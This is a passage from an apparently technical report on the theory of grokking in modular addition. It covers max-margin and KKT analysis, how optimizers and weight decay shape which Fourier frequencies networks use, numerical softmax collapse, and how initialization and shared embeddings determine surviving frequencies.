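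2. **With symmetric multipliers, a neuron's gradient stays within its own frequency.** The symmetry assumption is that μ(a,b,c) depends only on the offset d = c − a − b between the wrong answer and the correct one. All cells of the table then count equally. The terms u_a² and v_b² cancel from the weighted sum of margins, as they did in the proof of the full-coverage theorem, and only products of u, v and w remain. If v and w are waves of frequency k, the gradient for u is also a wave of frequency k. The same holds for v and w.
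3. **An optimum within a smaller set satisfies the full conditions.** Take the network with the smallest norm among those whose living neurons each use one frequency from a set S. It satisfies the second KKT condition for all changes that stay within those frequencies. By the first two steps, the gradient has no component in any other direction, so the network is a KKT point of the full problem.

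The symmetry assumption does not hold for every network, but one can check it directly in some examples. Suppose that every living neuron has three waves of the same amplitude α, with phases satisfying φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, and that the neurons at each frequency combine into a pure cosine. For a neuron of frequency k, the second KKT condition then reduces to α p M_k = 1, where M_k is the sum of μ(d)(1 − cos(2πkd/p)) over all offsets d.

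With only one frequency, we can satisfy the equation by giving positive multipliers to the two closest wrong answers and scaling them. A network that computes one clean cosine with equally strong neurons is therefore a KKT point, even though it leaves out all the other frequencies.

If several frequencies are equally strong, M_k must be the same for each. This is true of the full set, and also of the previous section's seven frequencies modulo 71 (1, 20, 23, 26, 30, 32 and 34), because multiplying those seven by any one of them gives the same set, apart from signs. The table compares these KKT points, assuming the same number of neurons for each frequency.

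| Frequencies used at p = 71 | Logit gap | L2 normalized margin, relative to the seven frequencies | Share of the maximum L2,3 normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0039 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| The seven listed above | 5.30 | 100% | 75% |
| All 35 | 35.5 | 60% | 100% |

The full-coverage theorem identifies the best solution under the L2,3 norm. But because all three kinds of network are KKT points under both norms, the KKT conditions alone do not rule out a single-frequency network with 0.4% of that solution's margin.

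Gradient descent can also stay at such a point. If training on the complete table starts from a clean single-frequency network, the network's logits depend only on the offset d, and so do the probabilities in the loss gradient. Each active neuron then grows in proportion to its current weights, while dead neurons don't change. Training therefore scales up the network's weights without changing their direction, so the normalized margin never improves.

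Training from random initialization doesn't start at such a point, because random weights contain every frequency. The squared-activation networks that Morwani and colleagues trained with an L2,3 penalty ended with all 35 frequencies. The derivation shows that training could end with missing frequencies, but not how often this happens.

The norm also affects how easily a missing frequency can return. With the squared activation, giving a few dead neurons small weights of size ε changes the logits by an amount proportional to ε³. Under the L2 norm, these neurons add an amount proportional to ε² to the squared norm, which outweighs any gain in margin when ε is small. Under the L2,3 norm, the added penalty is also proportional to ε³, so the gain can outweigh the penalty even when ε is tiny. Adding a small amount of any other frequency to the single-frequency network then lowers the penalty required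 for a given margin, so this network is not a local optimum under the L2,3 norm.

Ordinary weight decay could therefore make it harder for a squared-activation network to recover a lost frequency. The same mismatch occurs in a ReLU network with an embedding if a new frequency needs its own embedding directions, because three sets of weights must grow from zero. In a one-hot ReLU network, a small neuron's effect on the logits and the squared norm it adds are both proportional to ε², so its benefit can offset its weight-decay penalty.

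This resistance applies only to dead neurons, so the network need not be a local optimum in every direction. If two complete groups of neurons produce the same cosine, moving strength from one group to the other keeps the cosine clean and lowers the L2 norm.

### Adam and Muon maximize other margins

The theorems so far are about gradient descent, but most experiments on modular addition use Adam or AdamW. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that the optimizer determines which norm the max-margin problem uses. With Adam, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the max-margin problem with the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight. Muon turns each matrix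 update into an orthogonal matrix, and its norm is the largest factor by which any of the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector.

The proof requires a smooth homogeneous network, two classes and a decaying learning rate. For a network of degree 3, the rate must fall faster than t^(−2/3), but many experiments on modular addition keep it constant. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin. Ji and Telgarsky proved this for gradient flow.

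They leave out the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. They recount that Bohan Wang and colleagues kept this constant in a 2021 analysis and found a bias towards the L2 margin instead. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent, so which result is more relevant depends on how far training continues.

To test the theorem, Gronich and Vardi trained one-hidden-layer networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 2,048 images and ten random seeds. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. Adam and Signum, a related method that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, reached the largest L∞ margins. The results were similar for ReLU and squared ReLU, although the proof covers ReLU only under an extra condition that these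 runs appeared to violate.

The L∞ norm would change the predictions for modular addition in two ways. The following estimates are original and assume clean cosines.

First, a limit on the size of each weight favours different weights. With the squared activation, a neuron's average class-weighted margin is linear in each of its three lists of weights. If this limit is the only restriction, the margin is therefore largest when every weight is at plus or minus the limit. Each list then switches between two values, like a square wave. This fits the near-square waves in Swaroop's ReLU networks, which were trained with AdamW, although the theorem does not cover ReLU.

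Second, in a one-hot network of fixed width, every neuron can have full-size weights however many frequencies the neurons are spread over. This favours using all frequencies, as the L2 norm does at degree 2. An embedding changes the result, because the frequencies must then share both its coordinates and the hidden neurons. If K frequencies each get an equal share of both, the height of each cosine is proportional to 1/K². At p = 113, the transformer's five key frequencies would then give about five times the margin of all 56. Under both the L2 and the L∞ estimates, an embedding should therefore reduce the number of frequencies.

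### What AdamW's weight decay does

AdamW applies weight decay outside Adam's rescaling, so its endpoint generally does not minimize the loss plus an L2 penalty. Gronich and Vardi report that Xie and Li (2024) showed that, for smooth models, AdamW's limit points are KKT points of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping the L∞ norm of the weights below a bound.

The value of the bound follows from the update rule. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, Adam's part of the update moves a weight by about η when its gradient is steady, and the decay shrinks the weight by ηλ times its magnitude. The two balance when the weight's magnitude is 1/λ. At a KKT point, each weight either has this magnitude or has a loss gradient of zero. Nanda and colleagues and Swaroop trained their networks with a weight decay of 1, so no weight should end up with a magnitude much larger than 1.

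The L2 costs in the previous section therefore do not apply directly to networks trained with AdamW. They better fit the architecture comparison by McCracken and colleagues, who used Adam with an L2 penalty. Training with that penalty converges only to points where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. Adam's rescaling can change which of these points training reaches, but it does not change the points themselves.

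### Learning rules and the number of frequencies

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that changing the learning rule can change how many frequencies a network relies on. At p = 31, networks trained by backpropagation with Adam needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies to keep 95% of their test accuracy, while those trained with deep feedback control needed 9.3. Deep feedback control uses a controller to push the network's output towards a target, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity.

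This comparison provides little evidence about the theorems above. The networks had one-hot inputs, two hidden ReLU layers of 256 neurons each, and biases. The biases make them non-homogeneous, and the full-coverage theorem does not apply to them because they have a second hidden layer. They also trained on only 60% of the pairs, with an L2 penalty of 10⁻³.

The two learning rules also use different error measures, cross-entropy for the Adam networks and squared error for the controller. An exact fit under squared error requires every frequency, whatever the norm, as in Tian's experiments. The increase from 6.7 to 9.3 could therefore come from the error measure as well as from how the networks assign updates to their neurons.

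A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It keeps backpropagation, Adam and cross-entropy, but rescales the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron's gradient has the same length before it enters Adam. This kept more neurons in use, and the networks again relied on more frequencies:

| Strongest frequencies kept | Test accuracy, ordinary gradients | Test accuracy, equalized gradients |
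|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

The additional frequencies did not come with a larger margin relative to the norm. The paper gives an average margin of 5.02 and a parameter norm of 26.1 for ordinary gradients, 5.15 and 26.7 for equalized gradients, and 0.54 and 13.1 for deep feedback control. If we ignore the biases and treat the networks as homogeneous of degree 3, dividing each margin by the cube of the norm gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, respectively (original calculation). The margins are averages over the training examples, so the smallest margins could differ more.

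## How far finite weight decay and finite training time fall short

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved the theorem that links weight decay to the max-margin solution in *Regularization Matters*. They add a penalty λ‖θ‖^r, for any r > 0, to the average cross-entropy loss of a homogeneous network and consider the weights θ that minimize the total. As λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of these weights approaches its maximum. The theorem holds for any norm, depth and width, so it covers both the L2 and L2,3 penalties.

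For small λ, the loss behaves roughly like exp(−γ‖θ‖^ν), where γ is the normalized margin and ν is the homogeneity degree. Networks of the same norm have the same penalty, but the one with the largest γ has by far the lowest loss.

This leaves two gaps. Real penalties have a fixed strength instead of a vanishing one, and training may not find the weights with the lowest total of loss and penalty. Wei and colleagues close the second gap only for networks of degree 2 with one infinitely wide hidden layer. They show that a noisy version of gradient descent comes within any chosen distance ε of the lowest total in a time that grows polynomially with 1/ε. The noise re-initializes a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step, so no useful direction goes without neurons for long. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and ReLU doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness condition. Wei and colleagues leave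 finite networks to future work.

### The best network at a finite penalty

The calculations in this subsection are original. They start with a network for p = 113 that gives the correct answer the logit s and every wrong answer the logit 0. Its loss is log(1 + 112e^(−s)). At degree 2 the squared norm is proportional to s, so an L2 penalty equals cs for some slope c. The total is lowest when the combined probability of the wrong answers equals c, which gives

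s = log(112(1 − c)/c).

The best logit s is about 9.3 when the penalty has a slope of 0.01 and about 13.9 when the slope is 0.0001, so a penalty 100 times weaker raises the best logit by only about 50%.

At such moderate logits, the loss depends on more than the margin, which involves only the closest wrong answer. The loss sums e^(−lead) over all 112 wrong answers, where the lead is the correct logit minus the wrong one. A wrong answer whose logit is 2 below the closest one's still adds 14% as much to the sum.

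The network with frequencies 1, 4, 7, 16, 28, 30 and 49 had a logit gap of 4.47 in the earlier comparison, with 14 wrong answers tied for closest. If it has the same squared norm as the full network at degree 2, those 14 receive 68% of the wrong answers' combined probability at a slope of 0.01, and the other 98 receive the rest. At a slope of 0.0001, the share of the closest 14 rises to 85%.

A network that uses all 56 frequencies equally needs a larger margin than one that uses the seven frequencies to reach the same loss, because all 112 wrong answers tie. For a combined wrong probability of 1%, it needs a margin of 9.3 instead of 7.5. The table shows the squared norm the seven frequencies need relative to the full set.

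| Basis of comparison | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same margin | 58% more | 32% less |
| Same loss, with 0.01% wrong probability | 35% more | 39% less |
| Same loss, with 1% wrong probability | 27% more | 41% less |

A finite penalty thus favours small sets of frequencies more than a comparison of margins suggests. In the degree-2 model with clean cosines, however, the full set is still best at every penalty strength, unless the penalty is so strong that zero weights are best. The loss in this model is a convex function of the cosines' heights, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the heights. Relabelling the numbers modulo p moves the heights from one frequency to another without changing the total of loss and penalty. Averaging the heights over all relabellings gives every frequency the same height, and by convexity this can't increase the total.

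Under the conditions of the full-coverage theorem, the result is exact and doesn't need clean cosines. The theorem's proof shows that a network's average lead is at most γ* times the cube of its L2,3 norm. Because the cross-entropy loss is convex, a network with a given average lead has the lowest loss when all its leads are equal. A max-margin network reaches this maximum with equal leads, so it has the lowest loss of any network with the same L2,3 norm. Any penalty that increases with this norm therefore favours a max-margin network, even if the penalty's strength doesn't approach zero. In the squared-activation experiments of Morwani and colleagues, any shortfall could come only from training failing to find the best network.

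Above degree 2, a finite penalty has a much larger effect. In the max-margin limit, the full set of frequencies is a local optimum at every degree. At a finite penalty it often isn't:

1. Suppose all cosines have height A, and the wrong answers have a combined probability P. Shift small amounts of height between frequencies while keeping the sum fixed. The loss curves upwards, with a second derivative of Pp/(2(p − 1)) per unit of squared change.
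2. The penalty on each frequency is proportional to A^(2/ν), which curves downwards. At the best A, its second derivative is −(1 − 2/ν)Pp/((p − 1)A).
3. The upward curve wins only if A is greater than 2(1 − 2/ν). The lead s equals Ap/2, so the full set is a local optimum only if s is greater than (1 − 2/ν)p.

At degree 3 and p = 113, the lead would have to exceed 37.7, which means a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on all the wrong answers. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which would mean a lead of 20 if all its wrong answers tied. With an L2 penalty of realistic strength, a degree-3 network that used all 56 frequencies equally could lower the sum of its loss and penalty by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others.

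The threshold grows with p, while the lead grows only with log p. At degree 3 and a wrong probability of 1%, the full set of frequencies is a local optimum for odd primes up to 23. At 0.01%, this extends to 37. Networks trained on small moduli may therefore keep all frequencies, even if the same architecture would drop some at p = 113.

These results apply to an L2 penalty in the loss. AdamW's decay, which limits the size of individual weights, needs a separate calculation.

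### Fitting first, shrinking later

How training approaches a low-norm solution is a separate question from which solution is best. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that gradient flow with a small weight decay λ has two phases. The weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of points where the loss gradient is zero. After a time of about 1/λ, they start to drift along this set in the direction that reduces the L2 norm fastest.

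Their matrix-completion experiment shows the two phases. They hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and fitted the rest with a product of two matrices, allowing the product a rank of up to 10. The training loss fell to nearly zero by about time 1, when the fitted matrix still had far more than three large components. From about time 100, weight decay shrank all but three of them, and by about time 10,000 the fitted matrix had recovered the original.

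As λ goes to zero, the end points of the drift approach KKT points of the norm on the zero-gradient set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these points have the smallest possible norm. If the drift converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, the weights stay near it even if a solution with a smaller norm exists elsewhere.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth and that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues point out that the boundedness assumption excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, and they leave this case open. Modular addition trained with cross-entropy is one of these tasks. Its loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there are no zero-loss weights to drift along.

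Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar result for networks trained with squared error. In a toy example, a model with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts at the weights (−1, 1) and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. The weights quickly move to about (0, 2), which fit the example but don't add correctly in general. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), the point on the line with the smallest norm, where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

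Musat proves that a network starting at zero loss stays as close as desired to the zero-loss set if weight decay is weak enough. Near that set, the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to it, so only weight decay can move the weights along it. The proof assumes that the set has no singular points, where its dimension can change. Musat shows that this assumption holds for almost every choice of target outputs, but it could still fail for a particular choice, such as an addition table. Neither Musat nor Boursier and colleagues prove that the weights reach the global minimum of the norm.

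Musat also tested the idea on modular addition. In small ReLU networks trained with squared error, the weight updates matched the norm-reducing direction best while the networks were generalizing. A simulation with p = 37 kept the training loss at exactly zero and updated only the first layer with the predicted gradients. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000.

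These squared-error results can't explain missing frequencies on a complete table, where an exact fit needs every frequency.

### How long the drift takes

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that with decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, the weights are an average of recent updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. This decay time is a convenient unit for comparing runs. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had a decay time of 1,000 steps, so its 40,000 training steps lasted 40 decay times.

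*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is proportional to 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms before and after. Across 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and a parity task, the delay scaled inversely with weight decay λ (R² = 0.97) and with the learning rate η (R² = 0.92). The norm ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in the addition experiments, so its logarithm ranged only from 2.0 to 3.3.

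The theory assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights. The formal condition for this is a width far above 2,000, but the transformers had a width of 128, so the measurements are better evidence for the scaling than the proof is.

The delay measures when accuracy rises, which can happen long before the margin reaches its maximum. He et al. observed a late stage of training after this rise in a ReLU network trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. The test loss first dropped sharply as each neuron approached a single frequency. Weight decay then dominated training and slowly raised the test accuracy further.

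### Sparse solutions that training seldom finds

Even a network trained for many decay times may miss the solutions that its penalty favours. In ReLU networks, L2 weight decay amounts to a penalty on the product of each neuron's input and output weight norms. This penalty allows solutions in which many neurons are exactly zero, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *PathProx* that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay seldom reaches them.

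PathProx, an alternative to ordinary weight decay, optimizes the product penalty directly. After each gradient step, it rescales each neuron's input weights to length one and shortens its output weights by a fixed amount. If the output weights are shorter than that amount, it sets them to zero. Ordinary weight decay shrinks weights only in proportion to their size, so it can bring them close to zero without removing them.

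The difference was large in convolutional networks for image recognition:

| Task | Active units, weight decay | Active units, PathProx |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1,000 images | 100% | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits, full dataset | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 48% |
| Street-view house numbers | 100% | 44% |

In another test, Yang and colleagues took a three-layer digit classifier, removed all neurons whose norm product was below 10⁻⁵, and then continued training. Weight decay always left at least 64% of the neurons active, while PathProx found much sparser solutions.

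The shortfall seems to come partly from limited training time. In a small two-class example, both methods eventually reached the same function, but PathProx reached it much faster. PathProx is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum, however, because its convergence proof covers only stationary points, where the gradient conditions for an optimum hold.

Stopping this kind of search early leaves too many neurons in use. If the same happened to frequencies in a network with an embedding, where an L2 penalty favours small sets of frequencies, the network would keep more frequencies than the best solution has. Slow removal therefore can't explain why these networks use so few.

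In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier and Bowditch (2025) study poor local minima of the penalized loss in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They show that, for n training examples with d inputs each, these minima make up a negligible share of all local minima once the width is at least of the order of min(n^d, 2^n). They also show that a width of this order is necessary when the training inputs are mutually orthogonal.

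For a complete one-hot addition table, these widths are impractically large. At p = 7, with 49 examples and 14 inputs, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ neurons, and at p = 113 it gives about 10⁹²⁸ (original calculations). A large width also isn't enough by itself. Boursier and Bowditch found that training from a small initialization can still end in a poor minimum even when such minima are rare.

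The one-hot ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues nevertheless used every frequency with only 500 neurons. The general guarantee is evidently much more conservative than this task requires, perhaps because the addition table is so symmetric.

### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, the margin improves extremely slowly. A short derivation, original here, gives the rates for gradient flow once the weights grow in a nearly fixed direction:

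1. The lead s equals γ‖θ‖^ν, and the loss gradient is proportional to e^(−s), apart from a power of the norm.
2. The lead therefore grows at a rate of roughly e^(−s), so e^s grows roughly in proportion to the training time t.
3. The lead then grows like log t, and the norm like (log t)^(1/ν).

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the lead, and the normalized margin approaches its limit at a similar pace. At p = 113, a network can lower its loss by accepting a smaller margin if that leaves fewer close wrong answers. Having fewer of them can make up for a reduction of up to log 112, or 4.7, in the lead. As a share of the lead, this effect shrinks like 1/log t, where t is training time. It falls to 10% at a lead of 47, which a network with a lead of 9 would reach after training about 10¹⁶ times as long.

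This is why Morwani and colleagues raised the learning rate during training. The learning rates over their 40,000 steps add up to a total training time of about 1.6 million, compared with 2,000 at a constant rate of 0.05. Without a penalty, the difference would increase the lead by about 6.7.

Their runs did include an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴, and the higher learning rate increased its effect too. At a constant learning rate, training would have lasted less than half a decay time, so the penalty would barely have affected the weights. Their schedule covered at least 150 decay times (original calculations). Their evidence that gradient descent reaches the maximum margin therefore comes from a run that was effectively much longer than 40,000 ordinary steps.

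### Rounding errors

On a real computer, progress can stop altogether. Programs usually compute the loss of a correctly classified example as log(1 + Σe^(−lead)), where the sum runs over the wrong answers. When the leads are large enough, the sum is so small that 1 plus the sum rounds to 1, and the computed loss is zero. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse and show that it can prevent a network from generalizing.

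*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes two forms, absorption and underflow. In absorption, the small terms are nonzero but disappear when the program adds them to 1. In underflow, the exponentials become zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic with p = 113, absorption starts at a lead of about 17 to 21, depending on the order of addition, and underflow starts at about 100. In 64-bit arithmetic, absorption starts at about 37 to 41 (original calculations).

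The best leads worked out above, 9.3 and 13.9 for penalty slopes of 0.01 and 0.0001, are below all these limits. Rounding is mainly a problem for runs with very weak weight decay or none. It could also prevent a test of the max-margin limit, because at degree 3 and p = 113 the full set of frequencies becomes a local optimum only at leads above 37.7, and a 32-bit computation would lose the loss signal at much smaller leads.

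Prieto and colleagues tested two remedies, higher numerical precision and a softmax variant called StableMax, which replaces the exponential with x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. These terms grow and shrink much more slowly than exponentials. With StableMax and no regularization, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons generalized on three common grokking tasks. They conclude that generalization requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

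StableMax also changes which solution training favours, because the margin theorems require a loss with an exponential tail. Under an exponential loss, the closest wrong answer becomes increasingly dominant as the weights grow. Under StableMax, a wrong answer's influence depends on the ratios between logits, which stay the same when all logits grow by the same factor (original observation). A run with StableMax can therefore avoid rounding errors and generalize without approaching the max-margin solution.

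### Generalizing while the norm rises

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained one-layer transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107, using the StableMax loss and Adam without weight decay. Here too, the weight norms kept increasing while the networks generalized, even when they saw only 20% of the pairs.

However, these networks also learned to match the output probabilities of a transformer that had already generalized on the same operation modulo 113. Without this teacher, networks trained on 30% of the pairs using Adam without weight decay didn't generalize within 15,000 iterations. The experiment shows that a falling norm isn't necessary, but it doesn't show what a network without the teacher would have learned.

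A rising norm is also compatible with margin maximization, because without weight decay the norm keeps growing even as the normalized margin improves.

### Frequency counts in long runs

If networks use few frequencies only because they haven't trained long enough, the number of frequencies should rise during long training. But many published counts come from soon after generalization. For example, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained two networks without attention and one transformer on a task with modulus 97, using one seed each and training until they generalized. All three had embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies.

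Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 53, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and 10% dropout. All three generalized by epoch 800, but Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000. He tracked each network's core, the part of its internal activity that is necessary and sufficient for correct answers.

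The core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies in it approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched off weight decay at epoch 900 in copies of the same networks, the core stayed smaller and the number of frequencies remained stable. Dropout stayed on in both versions, so weight decay caused the difference, at least in networks that also have dropout.

The count of 26 needs some caution because Schiffman's method could count many weak frequencies alongside a few strong ones. He averaged the core's activity for each answer, fitted a linear map that carries the average for each answer c to the average for c + 1, and counted the map's rotations. If the 53 averages span 52 dimensions after subtracting their mean, such a map always exists and has all 26 rotations, however weak some of the frequencies are (original observation). A core of about 50 dimensions is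 close to this limit of 52.

Schiffman's removal experiments are stronger evidence. Throughout training, about the same number of dimensions was enough for correct answers, but he had to remove more and more dimensions to reduce accuracy to chance, because the networks had built up redundant copies of the computation. In separate runs modulo 31, 9 or 10 of the 15 frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power, a much larger share of the frequencies than the five of 56 in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

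Schiffman explains the growth by assuming that the squared norm equals the sum of the squared heights of the frequencies, which would mean that spreading the computation over more frequencies always reduces the norm. But in the norm formula used earlier, the squared norm of a frequency with height A grows as A^(2/ν) rather than A², which favours concentrating the computation in fewer frequencies when the degree ν is above 2. His calculation also requires a margin over only one neighbouring wrong answer, while a real network has to separate the correct answer from every wrong one.

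Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the high counts. Schiffman's runs lasted about 40 to 60 decay times, depending on how the program handled incomplete batches (original calculation), and Nanda and colleagues' transformer still had only five key frequencies after 40 decay times. Dropout is a more likely cause, because it favors redundant computation, and the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead of weight decay also had higher counts. Weight decay might contribute by keeping the loss and its gradients from vanishing, so that the network continues to adapt to the dropout noise.

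Repeating Schiffman's long runs without dropout would test this explanation. Recording each frequency's height in the logits, along with the normalized margin, would also show whether the extra frequencies bring the network closer to a max-margin solution or only duplicate what it already computes.

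## How initialization and width decide which frequencies survive

Nanda and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture and optimizer from different random seeds, and the transformers ended with different key frequencies. Something random at the start of training must therefore determine which frequencies remain. Whether it also determines how many remain depends on whether each neuron converges to a frequency independently or the neurons influence one another.

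### Competition inside a neuron

A neuron with random weights contains every frequency, and training usually leaves it with one. He and colleagues worked out how this happens in a one-hot network with squared activation, trained on the complete table with the same input weights for both numbers. For each frequency in a neuron, they follow the height α of its wave in the input weights, the height β of its wave in the output weights, and the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, where φ and ψ are the phases of the two waves. Early in training, these change as

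dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D,

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

Waves grow faster when they are taller and better aligned. If the misalignment D is more than 90 degrees, they shrink at first. Training also moves D towards zero, and does so faster for taller waves, so a small early lead keeps increasing.

The equations hold only while the weights are so small that the network gives all p answers nearly the same probability. In that state, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the neuron's other frequencies and of the other neurons.

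He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same magnitude κ, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably outgrows the rest in a time of roughly log p/(pκ). The proof assumes gradient flow without weight decay.

The waves in random weights don't start at equal heights, though. With Gaussian weights, their heights typically vary by about half the average. Among 56 random misalignments, the smallest two average about 3 and 6 degrees, and their cosines differ by less than 1% (original calculations). Starting height therefore probably matters more than the proof suggests. In simulations by He and colleagues, the waves that started tall and well aligned were the tallest after 10,000 steps.

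A ReLU neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* describes a single neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, that starts out active on only one cell. Its output weights count against the correct answer for that cell, so training reduces its activity until it dies. Its frozen weights have equal Fourier power at every frequency. In another version, the neuron stays active forever but memorizes one cell, again with equal power at every frequency.

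Both outcomes have a positive probability under Gaussian initialization for every prime p of at least 5, but that probability can be tiny. The chance that a neuron starts active on exactly one cell is less than (p²/2) × 4^(−(p−1)). This bound is about 5% at p = 5 and less than 10⁻⁶³ at p = 113 (original calculation). The counterexample disproves the claim that a lone neuron always ends up with one frequency, but its main construction would practically never occur at larger moduli. It also doesn't cover Adam or training on small batches.

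### Frequencies learned one after another

Neurons begin to interact once some of them have grown large enough to change the network's answers. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this stage for networks that start with very small weights. They call a neuron dormant while it is too small to affect the output and active once its norm reaches about one. A dormant neuron of norm r grows as

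dr/dt = νU r^(ν−1),

where ν is the homogeneity degree and the utility U measures how well the neuron's output matches the error that the active neurons leave.

The degree determines how much a neuron gains from a larger initial norm. Suppose two neurons have the same utility and start with norms of 0.02 and 0.01. When the larger one reaches norm 1, the smaller one has reached 0.5 at degree 2 but only 0.02 at degree 3 (original calculation).

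He and colleagues saw such runaway growth in practice. In their networks with squared activation, which have degree 3, a few well-aligned neurons often dominated the output while the others grew too little. They recommend normalized gradient methods to prevent this. Their ReLU neurons, which have degree 2, all ended with similar strengths.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern instead of a one-hot vector. In one experiment with p = 20, the pattern contained three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons with squared activations learned the strongest frequency first and the weakest last. A one-hot vector contains every frequency at the same strength, so the order in which a one-hot network learns them has to depend on its random starting weights.

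Once a group of neurons has learned a frequency, that frequency disappears from the remaining error, so dormant neurons can reduce the error only by learning frequencies that are still missing. Six neurons are enough for each frequency, and a network with 3p neurons eventually learns them all. This theory assumes squared error, which requires every frequency in any case.

Cross-entropy also favours missing frequencies, according to a calculation made for this report. Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 has learned one clean cosine, and nearly all the probability it gives to wrong answers is on the two closest ones. The loss gradient then favours an average missing frequency more than 600 times as strongly as the learned one, because another frequency can separate those two answers from the correct one much better.

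### Why independent neurons would cover every frequency

If each neuron's frequency were drawn independently and uniformly at random from F available frequencies, a network with M neurons would miss F(1 − 1/F)^M of them on average. The table compares this formula with the trained networks described earlier. The expected numbers were calculated for this report.

| Network | Neurons | Frequencies available | Missing on average with independent choices | Missing after training |
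|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot ReLU, p = 23 | 512 | 11 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| One-hot ReLU or square, p = 71 | 500 | 35 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Transformer, p = 113 | 512 | 56 | 0.006 | 51 |

Independent selection of a frequency by each neuron is enough to explain full coverage in the one-hot networks, even without any tendency to maximize the margin. It can't explain the transformer, which is missing 51 of the 56 frequencies. Even with only 100 neurons, independent selection would leave about 9 missing. It would typically produce five frequencies only if about five neurons were left.

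The neurons in the transformer must therefore have influenced one another in a way that concentrated them on the same frequencies. The interaction that Kunin and colleagues describe does the opposite and pushes neurons towards frequencies that others have not yet learned.

### How a shared embedding links the neurons

A trainable embedding can provide the missing link, because every neuron reads the same embedded vectors. The following model is original. Let e be the strength of one frequency in the embedding, and let h and w be the strengths of that frequency in a neuron's input and output weights. The neuron's contribution to the logits is proportional to the product ehw. If s is the push from the loss gradient towards this frequency, then, without weight decay:

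- A neuron's weights grow as dh/dt = s·e·w and dw/dt = s·e·h. A frequency that is twice as strong in the embedding therefore attracts every neuron twice as strongly.
- The embedding grows as de/dt = s × (the sum of hw over all neurons). The more neurons use a frequency, the faster it grows in the embedding.

The two effects reinforce each other. In a one-hot network, every neuron has its own random first-layer weights, so a frequency that is weak in one neuron can be strong in another. With a shared embedding, a frequency that is weak in the embedding starts at a disadvantage in every neuron.

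The frequencies also influence one another. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with an embedding on addition modulo 91, using 100,000 seeds. Networks that learned frequency 2 were less likely to learn 1 or 4. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to avoid frequencies related by simple sums and differences.

The logit gap may explain why such pairs are unhelpful. At modulus 91, the combined gap is 0.012 for frequencies 1 and 2 and 0.19 for frequencies 1 and 10, about 16 times as large (original calculation). On both frequencies 1 and 2, a wrong answer one step from the correct one scores almost as high as the correct one, so the second frequency adds little. If each frequency survived independently of the others, such pairs would be as common as any other.

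### Weight decay as a survival threshold

The shared embedding explains why neurons favour the same frequencies, but the others have to disappear as well. Weight decay can remove them. With an L2 penalty, the strength r of the weights that serve one frequency changes roughly as

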